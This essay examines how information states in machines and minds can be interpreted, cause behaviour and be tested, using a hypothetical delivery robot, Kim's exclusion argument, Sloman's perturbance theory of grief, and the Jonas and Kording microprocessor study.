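P*ᵧ*(the next input is *s*, and the hidden fact is then *h*) = P*ᵧ*(the next input is *s*) × P*_z*(*h*).

The belief assigned to the new state must be the one that a reasoner with the old belief ought to have after receiving that input.

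Take a machine with two states that stores the last symbol it received, A or B. It lives in a world where each symbol repeats the one before with probability 0.9. Let the hidden fact be which symbol comes next. The natural interpretation assigns to state A the belief that the next symbol will be A with probability 0.9, and treats state B in the same way. A rival interpretation uses 0.6 throughout. For a machine in state A, the two interpretations give these probabilities for the next two symbols:

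| Next two symbols | With repeat probability 0.9 | With repeat probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| A, then B | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| B, then B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| B, then A | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

Suppose an A arrives. On the first interpretation, the probability that another A will follow is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9. The machine is still in state A, and 0.9 is the belief assigned to that state. If a B arrives instead, the probability that another B will follow is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, which matches the belief assigned to state B. On the second interpretation, the corresponding probabilities are 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6 and 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6, so it is equally consistent. Any other repeat probability would also work.

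Under the 0.6 interpretation, the machine has a false view of its world, but nothing in the machine rules this interpretation out, so the machine alone does not determine the content. Virgo and colleagues intended this. Because a reasoner can be consistent and wrong, their condition uses only the machine's internal changes and not the world around it.

The condition does exclude some readings. Suppose someone interprets the same machine as working out which of two coins produces the symbols, where the first gives A nine times in ten and the second gives B nine times in ten. If state A stands for a belief of 0.5 in the first coin, then after another A the belief should rise to 0.9. But the machine remembers only one symbol, so it cannot gather evidence. It is still in state A, and its assigned belief is still 0.5. The interpretation can satisfy the condition only by assigning both states certainty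 in the same coin, and then the states no longer differ in content about the coin.

But the consistency condition is too strict for real hardware. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. Even a one-in-a-million chance of storing the wrong symbol would make all these transitions possible in the two-state machine, and so rule out every useful interpretation of it. Virgo and colleagues expect that approximate reasoning will have its own consistency conditions, and a test for brains or robots would need such a condition.

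### Choosing between consistent readings

Something outside the two-state machine has to favour 0.9 over 0.6. Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a designer's intention or evolution might do this, which would bring back the theories of function. Other components can also help decide between the two figures. Suppose the machine passes its state to a component that can stake 8 points on the last symbol's repeating and gets back 10 points if it does. On average, the bet gains 1 point if the probability of a repeat is 0.9 and loses 2 if it is 0.6. If the component is there to win points and always takes the bet, the 0.9 reading makes sense of what it does and the 0.6 reading does not. Any probability above 0.8 would justify the bet, so it does not show that the content is exactly 0.9.

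Success in a real environment also limits what can be inside a system. Control theorists have proved, in several versions of an "internal model principle", that under certain assumptions a controller that can cancel out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. For example, a heater that keeps a greenhouse at one temperature might contain a clock that keeps in step with the sun. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that any such internal model also has a consistent Bayesian interpretation, though a very simple one in which the beliefs change with time but do not depend on the inputs. The 2021 condition leaves out the actual world. This result connects consistency with it, but only under the principle's assumptions, one of which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate.

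Consistency is an even weaker requirement when an interpreter may choose a system's goals as well as its beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as an ideal agent, though the interpretation may be trivial. An interpretation describes an environment that the system takes itself to be in and a signal of success, and it fits if the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of success in that environment. For example, a broken thermostat that never turns on the heating can be interpreted as an ideal agent that believes doing so would leave it no chance of success.

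McGregor and colleagues say that it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent by such a belief, but their theory does not yet have a way to rank one interpretation above another. The theory also concerns the behaviour of whole systems rather than the contents of their parts. As a result, in their example, it doesn't distinguish the belief that a jar contains seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Someone may hold the first belief without the second, although both are true in exactly the same situations. A description of components can distinguish such beliefs, as with Pylyshyn's red and blue objects.

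## How information states can cause, explain and predict behaviour

An information-level description can predict what a system will do in situations new to it. The delivery robot is an example, here with round numbers instead of the earlier percentages. The robot is in the post room with a parcel for room 12. Two corridors lead there, one 20 m long and the other 35 m. Each end has a charger, so the robot needs only enough charge to get there. The battery monitor shows a range of 30 m.

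The planner picks the shortest route that the map marks as open and that is within the reported range. If there is none, the robot charges until there is one. If it meets an obstacle, it corrects the map and plans again from where it is, going back to a charger if it has to.

### Predictions from the map and the monitor

| Short corridor on the map | Short corridor in fact | Reported range | Real range | What the robot will do |
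|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 30 m | 30 m | Take the short corridor and arrive with 10 m of range left |
| Blocked | Blocked | 30 m | 30 m | Charge to at least 35 m, then take the long corridor |
| Blocked | Open | 30 m | 30 m | The same, though the short corridor would have done |
| Open | Blocked 12 m along | 30 m | 30 m | Drive 12 m, turn back, charge, then take the long corridor |
| Open | Open | 30 m | 18 m | Take the short corridor and stop 2 m from room 12 |
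| Blocked | Blocked | 40 m | 30 m | Take the long corridor and stop 5 m from room 12 |

The robot does the same thing whether the map is right or wrong about a blocked corridor, because the planner's only information about the corridor comes from the map. When the map wrongly marks the corridor as open, whether the robot gets back to the charger depends on how far away the obstacle is. If the obstacle is 12 m from the charger, the robot has 18 m of range left when it reaches it and gets back with 6 m to spare. If the obstacle were 18 m away, the robot would have only 12 m left and would run out of charge on the way back.

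An error in the monitor has no visible effect until a trip's length falls between the robot's real range and the reported one. If the real range is 22 m and the monitor reports 30 m, the robot still delivers the parcel on trips of up to 22 m.

### What a log of past trips supports

Suppose someone who knows nothing about the robot's design has a log of 500 deliveries to room 12, all made while the short corridor was open. Whenever the reported range was at least 20 m, the robot set out at once, and otherwise it charged first. This person cannot tell from the log what the robot will do with 30 m of range when the short corridor is blocked, because two different designs fit all 500 entries. A robot that compares its range with the length of its route will charge first, but one that treats 20 m as enough for any trip will set out down the long corridor and run out of power 5 m from the end.

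To predict that the robot will charge, one has to assume that it takes the route's length into account. This assumption is reasonable, but it is already a hypothesis about what information the robot uses. With a longer log that included blocked corridors and other destinations, a statistician could find the pattern without mentioning a map, and might predict similar trips just as well.

The description has an advantage when something that never varied in the log changes. If builders open a third corridor, 25 m long, and someone adds it to the map, the description predicts that a robot with 30 m of range will use it as soon as the short corridor is blocked. The description also rests on assumptions, mainly that the components will keep working as they have, but an engineer can check these one at a time, for instance by comparing the monitor with a voltmeter.

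### False contents and faulty processes

Suppose the robot keeps taking the long corridor although the short one is open. The map may wrongly mark the short corridor as blocked, in which case the planner is working correctly from false content. Or the map may be right, and a programming mistake may make the planner choose the longest route within range. Correcting the map would solve the problem only in the first case. The false map entry would affect trips that would have used the short corridor, whereas the programming mistake would affect trips to every destination with more than one route.

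A false content may come from a faulty process, such as a worn sensor, or arise without any fault, as when nobody tells the robot that a door is locked. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the monitor reads 10 m too high and the planner, through a programming mistake, subtracts 10 m from every reading. The robot behaves correctly until an engineer replaces the monitor. Then, when the real range is 25 m, the planner uses 15 m, and the robot charges unnecessarily before a 20 m trip. Someone who knew about both errors could predict this, but no one could infer it from the robot's behaviour before the repair.

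### Kim's exclusion argument

These predictions could all be correct even if information states caused nothing. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and the map's contents might predict the robot's movements even if only voltages caused them. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who gave its latest version in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). He argues against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones but are not identical with them. Sloman holds much the same view of virtual machines, so Kim's argument also challenges the claim that the map's contents cause the robot's movements.

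Kim's word for this dependence is supervenience. If a property supervenes on physical properties, then anything that has it also has some physical property that guarantees it. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct Kim's reasoning in detail. Here is the argument applied to the robot, where M is the map's marking the short corridor as blocked and M* is the planner's choosing the long one:

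1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. M* supervenes on a physical state, P*, such as a pattern of charges in the planner's memory.
3. P* guarantees M*, so M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*. M therefore causes P*.
4. M also supervenes on a physical state, P, in the map's memory.
5. P guarantees M, and M causes P*, so P causes P* too.
6. M is not identical with P.
7. An event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time unless they overdetermine it, as when two bullets hit someone at once and either would have killed.
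8. M and P do not overdetermine P*, because they are not independent of each other as the bullets are.
9. So M does not cause P*. This contradicts step 3, and the supposition in step 1 must be false.

According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim assumed that there are mental causes, so he rejected nonreductive physicalism rather than conclude that thoughts do nothing. For the robot, the matching conclusion would be that M is nothing more than P.

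If Kim's argument is sound, it seems to apply well beyond minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses the worry that it would also rule out causes in biology, geology and economics. Many people would rather doubt one of the argument's steps than accept that erosion never causes a landslide.

The mistake may be at step 6, which says that M and P are different properties, although the later steps are about events. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that Kim needs an unstated assumption about when events are identical, and that this assumption could by itself rule out nonreductive physicalism. One can say instead that a single event in the robot's memory is both the storing of certain charges and the marking of a corridor as blocked, much as one movement of a pen can be both a signature and the sale of a house. P* then has only one cause, so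 there is no second cause to exclude.

Step 7 is also less certain than it seems. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri suggest that it appeals to people because it sounds like a tautology. It is trivially true if overdetermination just means having two sufficient causes, but then M and P could overdetermine P* harmlessly. Step 8 assumes that overdetermination requires independent causes, and on that reading step 7 is a substantial claim that needs its own argument.

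### Causes that an engineer can change

Sloman thinks such arguments are appealing because people picture causation as a fluid that obeys conservation laws, so that if physics accounts for all of it, none is left for anything else. He points out that poverty can cause theft, although neither is a concept of physics. He prefers to analyse causal powers in terms of conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if something else happened. On this analysis, several different sets of conditions can each be sufficient for the same event.

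Software engineers rely on such conditionals all the time. If a program prints the wrong page, a programmer looks for the faulty instruction and changes it, expecting the printed page to change. Here an event in a virtual machine has a physical effect, and a key press is a physical event that affects the virtual machine. In *Supervenience and Implementation* (1998), Sloman argues that virtual machines have causal powers even when the physical machines beneath them are causally complete, so his account doesn't require gaps in physical causation.

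If the map had marked the short corridor as open, the robot would have taken it. But a conditional like this may not be enough to distinguish a cause from a sign. "If the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm" also sounds true, though a falling barometer is only a sign of a storm.

The philosopher of science James Woodward tests whether one variable causes another by asking what would happen to the second if someone changed the first from outside, which he calls an intervention. Changing the map's entry from "blocked" to "open" sends the robot down the short corridor, so the entry is a cause of the robot's route. The barometer's needle is not a cause of the storm, because pushing the needle up does not prevent the storm.

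Someone who sides with Kim can object that the engineer also changed the voltages, and that these alone may have caused what followed. Nobody can change the map's entry while holding every voltage in the map steady, whereas one could in principle move a barometer's needle while holding the air pressure steady. Critics argued that Woodward's theory, as he first stated it, required a cause to be changeable while its underlying physical states were held steady, and so implied that no higher-level state causes anything.

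Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand to control for a higher-level variable's physical realisation. An intervention on the variable also changes its realisation, in some way that fits the new value. Air pressure is a separate factor that affects both the barometer needle and the storm, whereas the voltages are just how this robot has that entry in its map, so there is no need to control for them.

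This works only if different realisations of the same value have the same effect. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition, because raising one kind of cholesterol is worse for the heart than raising another. The robot's makers design the map so that any voltage in a certain band counts as "blocked", but nothing guarantees that different realisations of a value in a brain will have the same effect.

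Woodward's account fits what engineers and experimenters mean by a cause. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect, and that the effect's depending on it is not enough, may reply that changing the map is only a convenient way of changing the voltages. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think the conception of causation Kim presupposes differs from the one used in science and everyday life, which puts the burden of proof on its defenders.

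### Red targets and scarlet ones

Stephen Yablo argues that the higher-level state is sometimes a better candidate for the cause than the physical one. In his main example, which Woodward discusses in *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Its being coloured would be too broad to count as the cause, because she ignores green targets.

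Yablo turns this into a test in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. The robot would still have taken the long corridor if its map had marked the short one as blocked with 4.8 volts instead of 5. The map entry therefore screens off the exact voltage and is more proportional to the choice of route.

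Proportionality is too strict a condition for being a cause at all. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagine a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. "X's being 3 caused Y to be 6" can still be true even though 22 would have had the same result. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls off a wall, although any weight over 20 pounds would have brought it down. It would be odd to deny that its weighing 32 pounds made it fall.

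Woodward accepts the point about X and Y and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A claim can be true but leave out some of what the effect depends on. For example, "the robot set out because the monitor reported 30 m" leaves out that any reading of at least 20 m would have sent it down the same corridor.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) also objects that mental properties are not related to physical ones as red is to scarlet. Shades of red exclude one another, so a surface cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over. But a robot could store the same map entry in two kinds of memory at once, with one as a backup. This weakens the analogy more than it weakens the test, because we can still ask whether the robot would have taken the same route with different voltages. Proportionality gives a good reason to explain the route by the map, but it doesn't show that the voltages cause nothing.

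### Whether the content does anything

Even if the map's entry is a cause, its effects may be due entirely to its physical form. Dretske's example is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing. Similarly, the planner responds to whether a memory cell holds 1 or 0, regardless of what the cell represents.

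This is the strongest objection to giving contents causal work, because none of the arguments against Kim refutes it. It also conflicts with how people normally explain actions. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* points out that if someone puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it is frozen, it seems to matter that the belief is about frozen water and not steaming water. But contents depend partly on a system's surroundings, which is why two identical robots can have information about different Joe Smiths.

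Woodward's and Yablo's own tests seem to support the objection. Those two robots make the same movements. If someone locks the short corridor without updating the robot's map, the map becomes false, but the robot sets out as before. Changing what the state is about, or whether it is true, does not change the robot's next movement if the state's form stays the same.

The objection is weakest for contents about the machine itself, such as a memory address in an instruction. An engineer could make the address refer to another location only by changing the wiring, which would also change the instruction's effect.

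Yablo replies that, for contents about the outside world, the objection uses too demanding a standard. On his principle, being screened off disqualifies a cause only when it is screened off by a part of itself, in the sense in which being red is part of being scarlet. A belief that has a specific inner state as a part is disqualified, because the inner state alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour. A "thin" belief, which leaves open most of what goes on inside the thinker, has no such part. Excluding thin beliefs as well would mean requiring a cause to screen off every rival and to be screened off by none.

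Yablo estimates how many candidates could meet that requirement. Suppose there are *n* candidates, and between any two of them each is as likely as not to screen off the other. A candidate then has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving a given rival, and the probability that none survives all its rivals is

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

This is 56 per cent for two candidates, 82 per cent for three and 98 per cent for five. The even odds are arbitrary, as Yablo more or less admits, but a rule this strict would also threaten to rule out many ordinary causes.

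The reply works less well for the robot than for a person, because an information-level description already includes a good deal about the inside, so the robot's map is not thin. Yablo's positive examples are more useful here. In one, a contestant wins a quiz because their beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. They would still have won if the facts about snacks had been different and their beliefs had changed to match, so a list of their actual beliefs would be too specific.

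Similarly, the robot delivers parcels reliably because its map matches the building. If builders rearranged the corridors and someone updated the map, the robot's memory cells would hold different values and its wheels would make different turns, but the parcels would still arrive. In another of Yablo's examples, someone catches a ball because seeing it lets them track it as it moves. The battery monitor likewise lets the robot track its charge by updating the reading every second.

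Dretske replies differently, by distinguishing what triggers an event from what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* uses this distinction to argue that mental and physical explanations can complement each other. A low reading triggers the robot's trip to the charger. It has that effect because engineers connected the monitor to the planner, and they did so because the monitor's readings vary with the state of the battery. Content therefore helps to explain why the connection exists, but not what it does today. An accidental copy of the robot would have the same connection without the history.

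We can reasonably concede that a state's content adds nothing to the force that turns the robot's wheels. But people mostly want an information-level description to explain why the robot reached room 12, went to a locked door or ran out of power 2 m short of its destination. These outcomes are relations between the robot and the building, and they depend on whether the robot's information about the building is right.

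### Where these predictions fail

The timing of behaviour depends on machinery that an information-level description leaves out. Suppose two robots fit the same information-level description, but one's planner takes two seconds to choose the lift and the other's takes twelve. If the lift doors stay open for eight seconds, only the first robot will get in.

Overload is a more severe problem of the same kind. Suppose the planner finds the shortest round trip by comparing every order in which the robot could visit its destinations, at a million orders a second. With ten parcels for ten rooms, there are 3,628,800 orders, and the robot leaves within four seconds. With fifteen parcels for fifteen rooms, there are about 1.3 trillion, and the robot waits in the post room for 15 days. The description correctly identifies the trip the planner would choose, but the robot never seems to choose one.

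An information-level description can include mechanisms that give a system some protection against overload. Sloman proposes a filter that keeps less urgent matters from interrupting deliberation, and an alarm system that reacts quickly to patterns without reasoning about them. He expects such alarms to make mistakes. From this description, one could predict that a robot with an alarm will sometimes brake for a shadow, but not how many messages it can handle before its planning breaks down.

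The effects of a hardware fault depend on where information is physically stored. If the map and the goal store share a memory chip and it overheats, the robot may lose both its routes and its delivery goals. With separate chips, it might lose only one.

The description may also divide the system wrongly. Suppose an investigator thinks the planner reads the battery monitor, when it estimates the range from the distance driven since the last charge. If a full charge lasts 100 m, both methods give a remaining range of 30 m after 70 m of driving, so the investigator's predictions are correct. Once the battery ages, the predictions start to fail, and replacing the monitor does not help. Disconnecting the monitor would have exposed the mistake earlier, because the planner would have behaved as before.

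These failures limit Sloman's conjecture that architecture matters more than mechanism, but there is a good case for it. If engineers replaced the planner with a neural network that followed the same rules, every prediction in the table would still hold. But if they kept all the machinery and cut only the link between the monitor and the planner, the robot might set out on a 20 m trip with 5 m of range. Woodward calls this kind of independence conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the higher-level facts are fixed, further detail about the machinery makes no difference to the outcome. He adds that a sufficiently different brain would make the generalisations of psychology false. As *Autonomy generalised* argues, the independence can also be partial, with some lower-level details mattering and others not.

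The conjecture fails for questions about speed, capacity or physical damage, and also when the mechanism affects which contents a component ends up with. Suppose the robot's map is a neural network that stores every corridor in the same set of connection strengths. Training it to treat the short corridor as blocked may also change what it stores about a neighbouring corridor, and the robot may start to avoid that one too. This would not happen in a robot with the same architecture whose map was stored as a list. An investigator could add the new false entry to the description after finding it, but to predict it they would need to know how the network stores its map.

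## Evidence from systems built to a known design

The delivery robot fits its description perfectly because both are invented. Real designs are a harder test, and researchers have worked with them in opposite directions. Sloman's group at Birmingham designed an architecture for an agent with many motives and asked what emotional states it could enter. Two neuroscientists took a computer chip that engineers understand completely and asked whether the methods of neuroscience would recover its design.

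### An agent that can lose control of its attention

In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that future robots would have emotions even if nobody built emotions into them, as a side effect of mechanisms that any agent with many motives needs. The Cognition and Affect project, which began at Birmingham in 1991, set out to work out the details. Sloman and two of his research students, Ian Wright and Luc Beaudoin, applied the resulting design to grief: Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, offer it as an example of explanation at "the information processing level". Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, describe a later version of the architecture, called H-CogAff. Its main components are these:

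- Motive generators respond to events and thoughts by producing motives, which specify something to bring about or prevent. They run all the time, whatever else the agent is thinking about.
- An insistence mechanism gives each new motive a level of insistence, which is a quick estimate of its importance and urgency.
- An attention filter lets a motive through only if its insistence is above a threshold. The threshold can vary, so a hungry agent that is under attack may not even notice its own motive to approach food.
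- Management processes deliberate about the motives that get through. They evaluate, plan and schedule, and can deal with only a little at once.
- Meta-management monitors and controls the management processes, for example by putting off a question until later.

The filter protects the management processes from constant interruption, so it cannot use them to determine whether a motive needs their attention. The system therefore has to assign insistence by rules of thumb, which are sometimes wrong.

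Suppose a man is writing a report at work, soon after the death of his sister. The two of them used to talk on the phone at one o'clock every day. With invented numbers on a scale of 0 to 10, the architecture would produce the following:

1. At one o'clock, a motive generator produces the motive to talk to her.
2. The motive gets an insistence of 8, because motives about her have been important for years. The rule of thumb does not check whether he can still act on it.
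3. The filter's threshold is 5 while he writes, so the motive gets through.
4. His management processes turn from the report to the motive and find nothing that would satisfy it. They call up memories and thoughts of what he might have done differently, and these set off more motives.
5. Meta-management detects that the report has stalled and puts off the whole subject until the evening. But it cannot reset the insistence of motives about his sister, so the next reminder starts the sequence again.

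Beaudoin called this state "perturbance". According to Beaudoin and colleagues, when someone is in this state, motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence the management processes, and would do so even if meta-management tried to prevent it. Perturbance is therefore a disposition, and the man may be in this state during an hour when he happens to work undisturbed, or before he has tried to stop thinking about his sister.

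A higher threshold would interrupt him less often, but a threshold of 9 would also block a motive to respond to a fire alarm if its insistence were 8. No single threshold suits every occasion. A motive's insistence also need not match its importance, its urgency or how strongly it drives behaviour. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme example of a tune stuck in someone's head, which may have none of these three and still repeatedly pass the threshold.

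No part of the architecture is designed to produce perturbance. Sloman and Croucher compared it to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks and too little memory spends most of its time switching between them. Thrashing isn't designed into an operating system either, but anyone who knows how the system allocates memory can explain why it happens. Herbert Simon's simpler 1967 theory identified emotion with the interruption of a central processor. In the Birmingham design, a motive can also take up part of the agent's capacity without interrupting its current activity, or make its thinking slower or more careful.

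### How well the design fits grief

Wright and colleagues worked from bereaved people's own accounts. Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, note that in these accounts thoughts about the dead person intrude, and mourners reject certain beliefs because they are too painful, describe ways of coping, and have wishes about their own emotional state. The intrusions correspond to insistent motives that pass the filter. Wishes about one's own grief require something like meta-management, since an agent without it would have no information about its own deliberation to form wishes about.

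The design also suggests why grief lasts. Wright and colleagues attribute it to an "attachment structure", which Beaudoin and colleagues break down into motives, motive generators, rules for assigning insistence, and plans, all concerned with one person. They regard grief as the slow dismantling of this structure. In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin compares it to moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. A driver learns the new rule at once but still has to retrain many habits of looking and steering. The delivery robot had a small version of this problem when it told a visitor the door was locked and then drove straight to it, because new information had reached one component and not another. A mourner can likewise know that someone is dead while other components still generate motives to see that person.

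This explains well how intrusive thoughts in grief could arise, but it is much weaker evidence that they arise this way in people. The accounts of grief guided the analysis, so their agreement with it is not an independent test. A quite different architecture might also produce intrusive thoughts. Wright and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their architecture is "part of the causal structure of the human mind", and they call it an early stage in the search for a deeper one.

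### What ran on a computer

Most of this was a design on paper. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) used a robot nursemaid as its test case, a job in which several charges can need attention at once. Beaudoin's 1994 thesis contributed the term "perturbance" and a detailed analysis of what goals and motives are. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudouin and Wright, 1994), a summary of the project, describes the architectures as "broad and shallow", meaning that they combined many capabilities but the group had implemented few of them in any depth.

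The program that came closest to the design was MINDER1, described in Wright and Sloman's *MINDER1* (1997). It was an agent with limited resources in a changing simulated world. Wright and Sloman call it a "partial realisation" of the architecture and report that perturbance could emerge from the interactions of its components. This is stronger evidence than the argument on paper, because a program can't rely on unspecified steps as a verbal theory can. But it demonstrates perturbance only in a simple agent, and no program reproduced the analysis of grief, with its attachment structure built up over years.

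### Three commentaries and a reply

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who had worked with Sloman at Sussex, was the most enthusiastic of the commentators. Beaudoin quotes her remarks at length in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*. Boden recalled that early AI had produced many models of emotion and personality, all too crude to be of much use, and that researchers then dropped the subject because even the pursuit of a single goal was hard to model. She thought Wright and colleagues had shown, in "potentially testable terms", what kind of information-processing system a mind must be if it can grieve. "Must" is too strong, because they described one kind of system that could get into such a state and left open how many others could.

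Boden also defended Wright and colleagues' decision to say nothing about consciousness, partly because mourners describe grief largely by saying what they cannot stop thinking about. The philosopher Dan Lloyd thinks Wright and colleagues conceded too much by setting experience aside, since the reports they explain are reports of experience. Lloyd was writing a commentary with the same title as Castelfranchi and Miceli's while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. The thought of losing someone brought on a pang of love for her, and he stopped working. He counts this episode as perturbance.

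Lloyd suggests that the architecture might also explain the pain of grief. Pain normally motivates a plan to remove its cause, but in grief no such plan exists, so a highly insistent motive is left without one. This breakdown might be the pain itself, and the lack of a plan might be why people find the pain so hard to describe. The suggestion is ingenious but too broad, because a person desperate to catch a train that has already left also has an insistent motive and no possible plan, yet feels something quite unlike grief.

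Castelfranchi and Miceli were more critical. They found the architecture speculative, and less formal and less fully implemented than rivals such as systems built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, though more interesting as psychology. They doubted that an account of disturbed attention could adequately explain human emotions. They argued that the study treated grief as a need for cognitive reorganisation and left out whatever else grief does for a person's feelings and motives.

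In *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin answered that they meant "information processing" as engineers do when they design software to control an aircraft. They held that information states in a suitable architecture can have all the causal powers that pain and pleasure need, but admitted that this is not obvious and left its defence for another occasion. Their reply answers a critic who thinks information is too passive to drive behaviour, but not the complaint about what grief is for, which concerns the requirements the design has to meet.

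### Perturbance since the 1990s

Beaudoin left the field for a time, and Sloman began to call the same state "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin has since gone back to the older word, "perturbance", and explains in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them* that it avoids disputes over what counts as an emotion. Many psychologists hold that emotions last hours at most, whereas perturbance can last for months.

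Others also took up the later architecture. In a chapter of *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), edited by Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, Dean Petters used it to propose explanations of six emotional phenomena that involve a loss of control. The 2020 paper extends perturbance to worry, obsession and limerence, the early phase of romantic love. Motives about one person keep getting past the filter both in grief, which dismantles an attachment structure, and in limerence, which builds one. The paper is theoretical and calls for experiments guided by such architectures, but it warns researchers against making predictions too soon.

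Beaudoin reports that a four-volume reference work on AI and cognitive science, dated 2026, will reprint the 1996 paper, and that a chapter applying perturbance to insomnia is in press. This work has widened the range of things perturbance might explain, but it has done less to settle whether people have the components the explanation needs.

### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) took a system whose organisation nobody disputes, collected the kind of data that neuroscientists collect, and tried to infer its organisation from the data. Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio inspired the study. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari Video Game System.

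The Visual6502 team had removed the chip's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the surface under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors. They used this wiring map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick.

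The design they hoped to recover is one that computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Small stores called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The upper layers of this description are information-level and include roles. In this chip's code, for example, the number 105 is an instruction to add when the decoder reads it and a quantity when the adder does.

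### What damage to the chip revealed

Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

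If disabling certain transistors stops only one game, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. But the games run on the same chip and differ only in the programs and data they supply to it. Suppose that one game subtracts two numbers while starting up and the others do not. Disabling a transistor in the subtraction circuit would then stop only that game, though the circuit has nothing to do with barrels or aliens. Information about Donkey Kong's barrels belongs to the virtual machine that the game's program creates, several layers above the chip's transistors.

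The damage showed that the 186 transistors are necessary for one game to start up but not for the others. It would be a mistake to infer from this what the transistors do or what they hold information about. Researchers who study brain damage in people are tempted to make the same kind of inference.

### What recordings of the chip revealed

Recording was no more successful. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a neuron, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to brightness. A neuroscientist who found such tuning in neurons might take it as a sign that they represent brightness. But for the five examples shown in the paper, the design rules out any direct connection with the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of the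 game have different pictures and use different operations.

Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip looked like brain signals, with rhythms that differed from place to place. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and were little help in working out how information moves through the chip.

Granger causality, a method for finding which region influences which, came closer. It tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of a second region's activity beyond what the second region's own past provides. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where results build up. For Donkey Kong, it also wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's known influence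 on the other registers. Someone without the design could not have told the correct findings from the errors.

The most ambitious analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. It approximates the table of activity *X* by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries,

*X* ≈ *WH*,

so that each transistor's activity is a weighted sum of a few shared signals. Jonas and Kording used six of these, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the six with 25 signals that they already knew the chip uses. Two matched opposite phases of the clock that keeps the chip in step, and another matched the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

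These are real signals, and the method found them without help, but it did not identify them. Jonas and Kording needed the list of 25 signals to recognise one of them as the read-write signal, and nobody has such a list for a brain. Even with the names, the result doesn't show what the chip reads, what it writes, or what it does with either.

### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. They concede that a brain is noisy, works far more in parallel than this chip does, and can reorganise itself after damage. The human brain also has hundreds of types of neuron, while the chip has only one type of transistor. But they point out that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, since it is small, has no randomness and allows any experiment.

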